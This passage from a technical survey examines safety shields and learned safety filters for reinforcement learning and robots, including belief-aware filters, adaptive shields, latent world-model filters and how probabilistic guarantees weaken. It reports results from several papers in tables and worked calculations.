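The safety value function works as before, except that it now depends on the belief $b$ as well as the physical state $x$:

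$$V(x,b) = \min\big\{\, g(x),\ \max_a \min_{w \in W(b)} V(x', b') \,\big\}$$

$W(b)$ contains every movement that is possible under at least one hypothesis the filter hasn't ruled out, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief. Since the formula includes the next belief, the filter can account for what it will learn later. It may let the car approach if the person's type will become clear before the car has to brake.

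In 1,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause accidents, the car with this filter stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter trained the same way but without beliefs, the car stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. The opponent had also learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that kept the car's belief close to even.

The system can fail because the inference ruled out what the person then does, or because the filter made a mistake even though the inference was right. The filter can make mistakes because a neural network only approximates $V$ in this 18-dimensional problem. A certificate for the whole system does not distinguish between these causes, so to reach a higher safety level, the designer has to raise the value of $V$ that the filter requires. This makes the filter more cautious everywhere, even where the inference works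 well.

Hu instead trains a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference will stay correct throughout the encounter. The starting states for which it predicts correct inference, and which also have a high enough $V$, form the "trusted inference region". Hu then certifies the filter on random starts from this region, using the formula for a shield that fails $k$ of $N$ fresh checks. Both certificates in the table hold with 99.999% confidence for encounters of ten seconds.

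| | All starts with high enough $V$ | Trusted starts only |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety failures | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |

In the first column, the inference was wrong in 475 encounters, and 71% of these ended in failure, compared with 0.5% of the encounters where it was right. Failures with correct inference dropped from 100 to 6, so the classifier also removed most of the starts in which the filter itself failed. It apparently detects difficult situations in general.

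The higher figure applies only to the starts that the classifier accepts. The classifier rejects about 4.7% of starts, and the car then has to hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter. If this fallback always failed, the overall risk could be as high as 5.4%, compared with 2.7% under the simple certificate. The overall bound is better than the simple certificate's only if the fallback fails in less than about 41% of rejected cases. That isn't hard to achieve with a cautious filter, but it is harder for a driver who has to take over in the middle of a dangerous situation.

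Without the classifier, the designer would have to raise the required $V$ to certify the same safety level, and the car would then reject far more starts.

Both certificates hold for the one opponent in the simulations. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent, and calls the guarantee distributional rather than worst-case. It would not cover a person who had found a better way to mislead the car. The method also assumes that the filter's actions don't change the distribution of encounters, although people react to how a car drives. These results come from a single simulated scenario.

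### Relearning the model from experience

A shield can also start with an incomplete model that improves with experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. While an agent learns its task, a program counts the outcomes of every action in every state. After every 1,000 episodes, it uses these counts to update the probability estimates and compute a new shield.

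This shield allows an action if the agent could then keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. Unlike the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, it keeps no risk budget, so small risks can add up to more than 5% over an episode.

The program can turn the counts into probabilities in several ways. Suppose an action has led to a skid in 18 of 90 attempts. The simplest estimate is 20%, with no allowance for error. An interval with a proven confidence level is very wide at first. If a 10% total chance of error is shared across 2,000 transitions, the interval runs from 0 to 44%.

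The default method gives narrower intervals but no proof that they contain the true value. It starts with a rough interval, say 10% to 90%, and treats it as if it were worth ten earlier observations. As long as the data agree with the interval, the new limits are

$$\frac{10 \times 0.1 + 18}{10 + 90} = 19\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 \times 0.9 + 18}{10 + 90} = 27\%$$

The shield then needs a rule for using an interval. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

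Robust shields can block an action indefinitely, because they block actions with too few data and the agent can't collect more data on an action while it is blocked. The agent therefore ignores the shield in 5% of its steps and picks a random action. When Brorholt and colleagues made it follow the shield in these steps too, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But ignoring the shield in some steps means that the shield isn't sound during training. In an episode of 20 steps, the chance of at least one unshielded step is 64%.

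The table shows how often the final policies produced an unsafe episode at each shield update frequency. Each figure is an average over 100 repetitions with the default method and a robust shield.

| Environment | States | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1,665 | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Ant passing a predator | 400 | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
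| Route between sinkholes | 400 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Choice between two roads | 202 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 2,000 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

Without a shield, the agent in the fourth environment chose a road on which 40% of episodes ended badly, and it crashed in 99% of episodes near the gravity well. The adaptive shield prevented most of this harm, but the agent earned much less reward. No update interval was best in every environment. Each update changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent has to adjust its policy.

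With the default interval, the aircraft ended up at 8.3%, above the shield's 5% target. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the agent finding a mediocre route early and using it often, which narrows the intervals along that route. Better routes have wide intervals, so a robust shield rates them as more dangerous and keeps the agent on the mediocre one. An assumption that is cautious for each action can therefore make the overall policy less safe.

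The shield must also look far enough ahead. When it looked 75 steps ahead instead of 100, the agent again chose the dangerous road. Near the gravity well, 47% of episodes were unsafe with a look-ahead of six steps. With 200 steps, 1.5% were unsafe, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

This method adapts much more slowly than a function encoder, which needs only the movements of the current episode. The method suits a robot that works at the same site for months. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't change, and the counts become misleading if it does. If a robot skids in 5% of 1,000 attempts on a dry floor and then in 20% of 100 attempts on a wet one, the combined counts give an estimated risk of 6.4%. The interval around this estimate is narrow because there are 1,100 observations, but the true risk on the wet floor is about three times as high.

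## Can a shield be trusted inside a learned world model?

Counting outcomes works for a model with a few thousand states. A robot that steers by camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so it can't count how often each outcome follows a given image. It can instead use a world model, which turns each image into a latent state, a vector of numbers, and predicts how this vector changes when the robot acts. A shield can then try out actions inside the world model, but a proof about such a shield initially applies only to that model.

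### How a world model predicts

A world model has two parts. The encoder $E$ computes the latent state $z_t$ from the current image $o_t$ and the previous prediction $\hat z_t$. The dynamics model $f$ then predicts the next latent state from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$:

$$z_t = E(\hat z_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

The previous prediction supplies information that a single image lacks, such as an object's speed. In some versions, both parts produce probability distributions instead of single vectors.

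Both parts learn from recorded images and actions, so nobody has to write equations of motion. Training adjusts the networks until the predicted latent state matches the one the encoder computes from the next real image, or until another network can reconstruct the image from the latent state. Applying $f$ repeatedly without new images simulates the future for a chosen series of actions, which is called an imagined rollout.

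FEARL's small network also receives a learned vector, but its rules must hold for every value the vector could take. A shield in a world model lacks this protection because even its information about danger comes from the latent state.

### Sampling imagined futures

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding. The agent's world model includes a network that labels latent states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield simulates several futures that start with that action and then follow the agent's policy. If too many of them contain an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none does, it picks an action at random.

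In a grid world, the shield simulated 20 futures of two steps each. On a fixed map, the trained agent broke the safety rule 0.3 times per 500-step episode, compared with 2.25 times without a shield. On maps that changed between episodes, it broke the rule 4.5 times with the shield and 33.7 times without. An older kind of shield, which could run the simulator's program, allowed no violations.

The agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. It did so about 14,000 times during training on the changing maps, nearly as often as the unshielded agent. He et al. also had to leave the shield off at first, because an untrained network might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. They state that their method gives up the formal guarantees of earlier shields.

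Approximate model-based shielding, which dates from 2023, recovered a conditional guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, extended it to continuous states and actions. Let $T(\cdot \mid s)$ be the true distribution of the next state under a fixed policy and $\hat T(\cdot \mid s)$ the learned one. The theorem requires their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, to be small in every state:

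$$D_{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat T(\cdot \mid s)\big) \leq \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n^2}$$

The shield can then estimate the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps to within $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, from

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

imagined futures. Half of $\epsilon$ covers the sampling error and the other half covers the model error, which may be at most $\epsilon/2n$ per step.

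For $\epsilon$ = 10%, $\delta$ = 1% and 20 steps, the shield needs 1,060 futures, which a computer can simulate. But the model's probability for any event in the next step may be off by at most 0.25 percentage points in every state, including states the robot has never visited. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, so a continuous model that makes a single definite prediction fails the condition unless it is exactly right. Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumptions non-trivial and cite earlier theory that shows when they hold for special classes of systems.

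They tested three variants in simulated navigation tasks with camera images. In the simplest task, a point robot broke the safety rules between 9,354 and 13,937 times in a million training steps. An agent that learned from penalties in the same kind of world model broke them 24,996 times and earned slightly more reward. In a harder task, violations fell from about 52,000 to about 30,000, but reward fell by a third or more.

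### A safety value function from imagined rollouts

A two-step simulation can't reveal a failure that becomes unavoidable long before it happens. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore trained a safety value function on latent states and called the result a latent safety filter. People first label images as safe or failed, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give negative values to the failures. The value function then follows the usual recursion:

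$$V(z) = \min\big\{\, \ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(\hat z')] \,\big\}$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted next latent state. The filter passes an action if $V(\hat z')$ is above a small margin, and otherwise uses the action that the fallback policy considers safest.

This lets a designer forbid things that nobody has a formula for, such as spilling sweets from a bag. In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a recording of a failed attempt, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

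The recursion uses an average where earlier recursions used the worst disturbance. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, the average is 0.8, so the action looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several samples as a more cautious choice.

Since a latent state can have hundreds or thousands of numbers, a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates $V$ from imagined rollouts that start from real images. To make the calculation converge, it uses

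$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\big\{\, \ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(\hat z')] \,\big\}$$

with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. This gives distant failures less weight. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 until an unavoidable failure in $k$ steps and −1 from then on. The formula gives $V = 1 - 2\gamma^k$, which for $\gamma$ = 0.98 is positive once the failure is 35 or more steps away. With $\gamma$ = 0.9999, that happens only beyond about 6,900 steps.

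For a simulated car with three state variables, Nakamura and colleagues could compare the filter with an exact solution. Working from images, the filter wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 safe starting states, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position. In the block task, a red block fell in 20% of runs, down from 36%.

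In another test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 of deliberate spills. A flawed controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet.

The same filter still prevented spills when only the appearance changed, with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&Ms, whose stiffer bags move differently. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder gives similar-looking bags similar latent states, while the dynamics model has learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They write that even a perfectly solved $V$ would give an assurance only relative to the training data, and their practical version has no formal assurance.

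### AnySafe: the situation to avoid as an input

A filter built on one classifier enforces one rule and must be retrained for a new one. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) makes the rule an input. The user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, the encoder turns it into a vector $z_c$, and one value function $V(z; z_c)$ works for all such images. Unlike the function-encoder vector in the previous section, which describes the physics to a policy, $z_c$ describes the constraint.

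The method needs to measure how close the robot is to the forbidden situation. A small network, the projector $P$, maps latent states to vectors in which only the features relevant to failure should matter. The margin is

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\text{sim}\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at most a threshold $\delta$. During training, random images from the recordings take the role of $z_c$, so $V$ learns to handle many constraints.

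The user labels which pairs of images show the same failure, and conformal prediction uses these labels to set the threshold $\delta$ so that a new matching pair falls below it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is averaged over constraints as well as states, so at $\alpha$ = 10%, the filter could miss every failure for some constraint images if those images account for no more than a tenth of the matching pairs.

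Agrawal and colleagues prove that a user can change $\delta$ without retraining. Subtracting $\delta$ from every margin also subtracts it from every minimum, maximum and average in the recursion, so the new value function is $V - \delta$. The proof assumes that training has found $V$ exactly. Conformal prediction covers only the similarity measure, and the method assumes that errors in $V$ are small.

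In simulation, a car had to avoid a circle with a radius of half a metre. The table compares filters by how many unsafe states they rated as safe, and by how often their fallback policy kept the car out of the circle when that was possible.

| Filter | Input | Unsafe states rated safe | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed circle | true position | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| Any circle | true position | 5.0% | 98.8% |
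| One fixed circle, with a classifier | image | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| One fixed circle, with the similarity measure | image | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe | image | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | image | 48.0% | 83.6% |

AnySafe and the fixed image-based filter with the similarity measure both made twice as many dangerous misjudgements as the fixed filter with a classifier. The increase therefore comes from replacing the classifier with the similarity measure, and handling many constraints added almost nothing. AnySafe's share of dangerous misjudgements rose to 22% when training used only nine typical constraint images.

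Agrawal and colleagues then calibrated the same filter for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. Each average is larger than the circle's radius, but the car entered the circle in 8% to 12% of runs.

In the hardware test, a robot arm swept small objects across a table with a brush, and an image showed where the objects must not end up. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards various forbidden regions and replayed them with the AnySafe filter on. The objects were inside the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse because the requested region often lay between theirs. In one such case, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the three fixed filters did. Lowering $\alpha$ from 10% to 1% made the arm stop further away.

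AnySafe needs labelled distances to train the projector, and it handles only constraint images like those in the world model's training data. A user can specify a new forbidden spot on a familiar table, but the method offers no assurance for kinds of accident absent from that data.

### Three errors between the proof and the world

A latent filter can go wrong in three places:

- The encoder may give the same latent state to two real states, one safe and one unsafe.
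- The dynamics model may predict the wrong next latent state.
- The value function may be wrong even for the world model it came from.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that the first error alone can make a shield fail. In its example, a cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but drops the cart's position. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on what the encoder keeps and on the force applied, so the latent model can be exact.

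They simulated two runs with the same pole movement. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre, and in the other it started at 1.5 m and was moving outwards. The latent states, actions and prediction errors were identical throughout, but the first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds. No monitor that reads only latent states and actions could have distinguished the runs. Mootz and colleagues prove that no latent certificate of safety exists for a system like this, in which the hidden quantity does not affect the latent state, can grow without limit and makes the system less safe as it grows.

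A hidden quantity that settles down by itself does less harm, because it can vary only within a limited range. For this case they prove a bound. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety of the real state $x$ and $\phi(z)$ a barrier function on latent states. The bound uses four numbers:

- $\gamma$ is now the largest difference between the true and the predicted rate of change of the latent state.
- $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$.
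- $\alpha$ is the constant in the barrier condition.
- $D$ is the largest drop in true safety between real states that share a latent state, measured from a reference state that $\phi$ does not overrate.

If the system starts with $\phi \geq -L\gamma/\alpha$, then at all later times

$$h(x) \geq -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + D\Big)$$

The barrier condition lets $\phi$ fall at a rate of at most $\alpha\phi$ in the latent model. The real latent state can move differently, so $\phi$ can fall faster than this by up to $L\gamma$. At $\phi = -L\gamma/\alpha$, the condition requires $\phi$ to rise in the model at a rate of at least $L\gamma$, which cancels the largest possible model error, so $\phi$ falls no further. The real state can also be less safe than $\phi$ indicates by up to $D$.

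Suppose $\phi$ measures distance in metres, with $L$ = 1, $\gamma$ = 0.2 m/s and $\alpha$ = 4 per second, and the encoder can't distinguish positions 30 cm apart. The two margins are 5 cm and 30 cm, so a robot whose filter works perfectly in the latent model may still end up 35 cm inside the forbidden zone. To rule this out, the designer has to subtract 35 cm from $\phi$ and check the barrier condition again for the result. If either $\gamma$ or $D$ has no known bound, the designer doesn't know how much to subtract, and the latent proof gives no guarantee about the robot.

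The theorem assumes that $\phi$ satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model, which excludes the third error. A verifier could in principle check this assumption, since $\phi$ and $f$ are both networks. But the neural barrier functions that Vertovec and colleagues verified had two to four inputs, and the latent state of Nakamura and colleagues' simulated car has 544 dimensions. A verifier can't determine the first two errors from the networks alone, because they concern how well the latent model matches the real system.

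Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins for 60 small encoders of the cart and pole. They trained half of them only to predict the motion and imitate a good controller, and trained the other half to also keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The measured model error wasn't a guide to which encoders were better suited to a safety proof, and was somewhat larger on average in the second half. The estimated $D$ was 0.80 in the first half and 0.03 in the second, on a scale where $h$ is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its end. As a result, the bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders in the second half and none in the first.

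All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the encoders differed in what one could hope to guarantee. The estimates come from samples and don't certify any encoder. The encoders also received the true state as input, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

### Raising the threshold after an overestimate

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, April 2026) describes adaptive conformal filtering, which corrects a latent filter during operation. When the next image arrives, the filter recalculates the value of the last action and records how much it had overestimated that value. If it had rated the action at 0.5 and now rates it at 0.2, the overestimate is 0.3. Adaptive conformal inference turns the record of overestimates into a margin, and the value of the controller's next action has to exceed the usual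 threshold by that margin.

Under the theorem, the next state's learned value falls below the predicted lower bound in at most a share $\alpha$ of steps in the long run. Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha$ = 20% in their main test and describe the result as a soft guarantee. The guarantee applies to the learned $V$, so it would hold even if $V$ were wrong about which states are dangerous.

In a simulated car task with random disturbances to the steering, runs lasted about 600 steps. The learned value $V$ was below the threshold in 19.9 steps per run without a filter, 4.8 with a fixed threshold and 1.7 with the adaptive one. In a harder task with 1,000 steps per run, it was below the threshold in 287 steps without a filter, 140 with the fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive one at $\alpha$ = 10%. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with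 the adaptive one. These tests use the learned $V$ to decide which steps are unsafe, so they show that the filter keeps $V$ high, which is weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

### Widening the margin when predictions fail

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) objects that both values in this comparison come from the same world model, so they can agree when both are wrong. In the paper's simulation, a car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The adaptive threshold didn't respond for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle.

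An earlier method failed in the same test. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes UNISafe, which intervenes if the safety value is low or the world model is too uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree. On the slippery patch, the predictors all made similar wrong predictions, so the measured uncertainty stayed low.

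Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the camera then shows. The error is the distance $\|z_t - \hat z_t\|$ between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius $r$, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \leq r} V(z)$$

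When the car reached the slippery patch, the errors jumped, the radius grew and the fallback policy steered away in time.

Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their hardware test, there is 75% confidence that this happens in at most 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. For a run of 100 steps, the term is 17%, so the bound is 62%. They say the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes.

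The hardware test used a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters under three conditions, 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, the original latent filter and the adaptive threshold prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method still prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps (about two thirds of a second) late, the best of the other three filters prevented half as many failures as the new method. The search for the lowest value raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still within the robot's 67-millisecond time step.

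In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under changed conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The new method completed the most runs.

This approach addresses only the second error. In the cart and pole example, the prediction error is zero while the cart leaves the track, so the radius would never grow. The minimum also comes from the learned $V$, so the filter still treats a region as safe when $V$ wrongly rates it as safe.

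### How many safe actions must the filter block?

The first error also makes filters overcautious. If a safe and an unsafe situation share a latent state, a filter that blocks the unsafe one must also block the safe one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this overcaution in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using recorded actions whose outcomes are labeled safe or hazardous.

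Overlap is computed by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells, then taking the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject every recorded hazard only by rejecting every cell that contains one, so it must reject at least this share of the safe actions. If a cell holds 90 safe actions and one hazard, the filter must reject all 90 safe actions. A real filter can distinguish actions within a cell, so overlap is useful for comparing encoders but doesn't predict how a trained filter will behave.

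The test is a simulated maze in which a ball has to reach a goal. A block stands in a different place in each run and is visible only in the camera image. The test compares safety filters that use three different latent states: one from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model that also trains on the labels, and one from a separate encoder that trains only on the labels. Conformal calibration limited each filter's probability of accepting a new hazard to at most 2%. The same planner proposed the actions in every case.

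| | World model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions blocked | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards accepted, if caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

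Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block.

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the plain world model's filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Its latent state contained almost no trace of the block, although the block was in plain view. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The plain world model's filter did not make the right decision in both scenes for any of the pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs with two right decisions to 10%, and the separate encoder achieved 86%.

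The separate encoder can recover only what the image shows. The results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% bound applies to hazards like those in the recordings, which used random actions. A planner heading for a goal proposes different actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave a bound for those to future work.

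## Which guarantees survive approximation?

"Verified" might describe a latent filter that accepts at most 2% of hazards, a train that provably never passes its stopping point, or a robot that finished 18 runs without a collision. These claims differ in strength, and they weaken in different ways when a designer combines them or relies on them for a longer run.

The table ranks the main kinds of claim from strongest to weakest. In each row, "safe" can mean either that failure is impossible or that its probability stays below a stated limit.

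| Claim | Example | Assumptions | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every setting | Train shield of Feng and colleagues, with exact measurements | The model describes the real system, and Θ contains its setting | A wrong equation; a setting outside Θ |
| Safe in every setting of a set that contains the true one with stated confidence | Robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, built from samples | The data come from the system that the shield will protect | A change after the data collection; data selected for their values |
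| Safe in most settings drawn from a distribution | Policies of Schnitzer and colleagues | Deployment draws settings from the same distribution as the sample | New kinds of setting; an opponent who picks the setting; a redesign based on the sample |
| A limited long-run error rate | Adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues | The run is long, and each error becomes visible soon after it happens | A short run; one fatal error; a wrong measure of error |
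| No failures seen in tests | FEARL's 18 runs on a real robot | The tests resemble deployment | Failures too rare for the number of tests; a new controller |

One method can support several of these claims. The train shield covers every setting if its measurements are exact, but with noisy sensors its bounds contain the true values only with a stated confidence. Passing every test in a series supports a claim about most settings if the designer chose the settings at random after finishing the shield.

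A limit on the long-run error rate requires no assumption about how conditions change, but the standard method counts errors without regard to their physical consequences, as *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out. A robot that brushes a curtain in 1% of its steps has the same error rate as one that hits a person in 1% of its steps. The filter of Huriot and colleagues also doesn't certify its fallback policy, and only determines when to switch to it.

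*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* names "false confidence" as a primary risk of its own method, because users may trust a probabilistic guarantee where its assumptions don't hold. It recommends using a shield as one of several layers of protection.

### Confidence losses add up

A proof that relies on many uncertain facts can fail if any of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the errors are related.

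A grid world with 225 states and five actions has up to 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 transitions. If the designer doesn't know which of them can occur, the robust shield needs an interval for each. For an overall confidence of 95%, the level that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used, the intervals share a 5% allowance for error, so each may be wrong with a probability of only about one in five million. Such an interval is roughly 2.7 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, and narrowing it to the same width takes about seven times as many samples.

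The permitted risk adds to the risk that an interval is wrong. Suppose the shield limits the failure probability to 1%, with 95% confidence. If an interval is wrong, the proof no longer applies to the shield, so the overall chance of failure could be as high as 6%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% lowers that maximum to 1.1% and makes the intervals only about 13% wider.

Error rates add up in the same way. For example, the 45% in Cao and Bansal's bound on large prediction errors is the sum of a target for the online adaptation and a tolerance from the calibration runs.

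### Per-step guarantees decay

A wrong interval is a loss that the designer accepts once, whereas a risk per step returns at every step. If a shield keeps the system safe with probability 99.9% at each step, whatever happened before, then over 1,000 steps it guarantees only

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps last less than two minutes. Over half an hour, the guaranteed probability falls to about one in 66 million. This is a lower bound, so the system may do much better, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect that it will. To guarantee 99% over half an hour, the designer must limit the risk per step to about one in 1.8 million.

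A proved invariant doesn't weaken as the run gets longer, because it holds with probability 1 at each step and therefore over the whole run. A risk budget doesn't weaken either, because each risk the agent takes reduces how much it may take later.

*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) describes another remedy for systems with random disturbances. A controller that checks only the next instant can let small risks accumulate until long-term safety is unlikely. The paper's controller also checks one instant at a time, but it keeps the probability of staying safe over the whole horizon from falling below the required level. It needs a model to calculate that probability.

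A probabilistic safety guarantee still depends on the length of time it covers. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) lets the designer consider either the time left in the run or a fixed-length window that moves with the system. If every 100-step window is safe with probability 99%, the total risk over a run of 1,000 steps, which contains ten non-overlapping windows, could be close to 10%.

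### A certificate for unreliable perception

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield whose guarantee involves both kinds of loss. In one example, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The designer knows how the aircraft moves, but the neural network that reports its position is sometimes wrong.

The designer uses labelled images to count how often each true state leads to each report, then calculates an interval for each probability. The shield tracks a belief, which gives a probability for every state. Because the error rates are known only as intervals, many beliefs fit the same reports, so the shield maintains an envelope that contains all of them.

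Suppose there are two states, and the shield's belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.54$$

and the highest is 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore passes if the shield requires a probability of 0.5, but not if it requires 0.6.

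The general rule starts from a shield for perfect perception, which lists the acceptable actions for each true state. Each listed action keeps the system in the safe set with a probability of at least $\gamma$. The new shield allows an action if, under every belief in the envelope, it is on the true state's list with a probability of at least $\beta$. Each step is then safe with a probability of at least $\beta\gamma$, which gives

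$$\Pr[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}] \geq (\beta\gamma)^H$$

with confidence $\lambda$ that all the intervals contain the true error rates. The confidence doesn't depend on $H$. The taxiing task has 16 states and 16 possible reports, so there are 256 intervals. For $\lambda$ = 95%, each may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.02%.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the certificates with 200 simulated runs for each condition. In the obstacle task, a robot crosses a grid with 50 states but receives only three different reports. The perception errors were either random within the intervals or tuned by a search program to cause failures. In both tasks, $\gamma$ was 1.

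| Task | $\beta$ | Certified safety | Runs without failure, random errors | Runs without failure, tuned errors | Runs stuck, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, 20 steps | 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 65.0% | 12.0% |
| | 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 21.5% |
| | 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 26.5% |
| Obstacle, 25 steps | 0.85 | 1.7% | 88% | 82% | 65% |
| | 0.90 | 7.2% | 88% | 90% | 71% |
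| | 0.95 | 27.7% | 94% | 92% | 81% |

Every measured value exceeds its certificate, as it should, but the gaps are 30 to 86 percentage points. The proof assumes the worst allowed error at each of the 20 or 25 steps and treats every unlisted action as a failure. With $\gamma$ = 1, the certificate depends only on $\beta$ and the number of steps, so it can't reflect how well the controller drives. For the taxiing task with random errors, raising $\beta$ from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly tripled the certificate, while the share of failed runs rose from 25.5% to 34%, possibly by chance.

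The measured safety is also poor. At $\beta$ = 0.95 with random errors, only 39.5% of taxiing runs reached the end, and 26.5% got stuck when the shield blocked every action. A stuck run doesn't count as a failure here, but a moving aircraft can't stop choosing actions, so a real system would need a fallback that the theorem doesn't cover. Certifying 99% safety over 20 steps would require $\beta$ = 0.9995, and such a strict shield would probably block even more actions.

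### Shields that allow slightly risky actions

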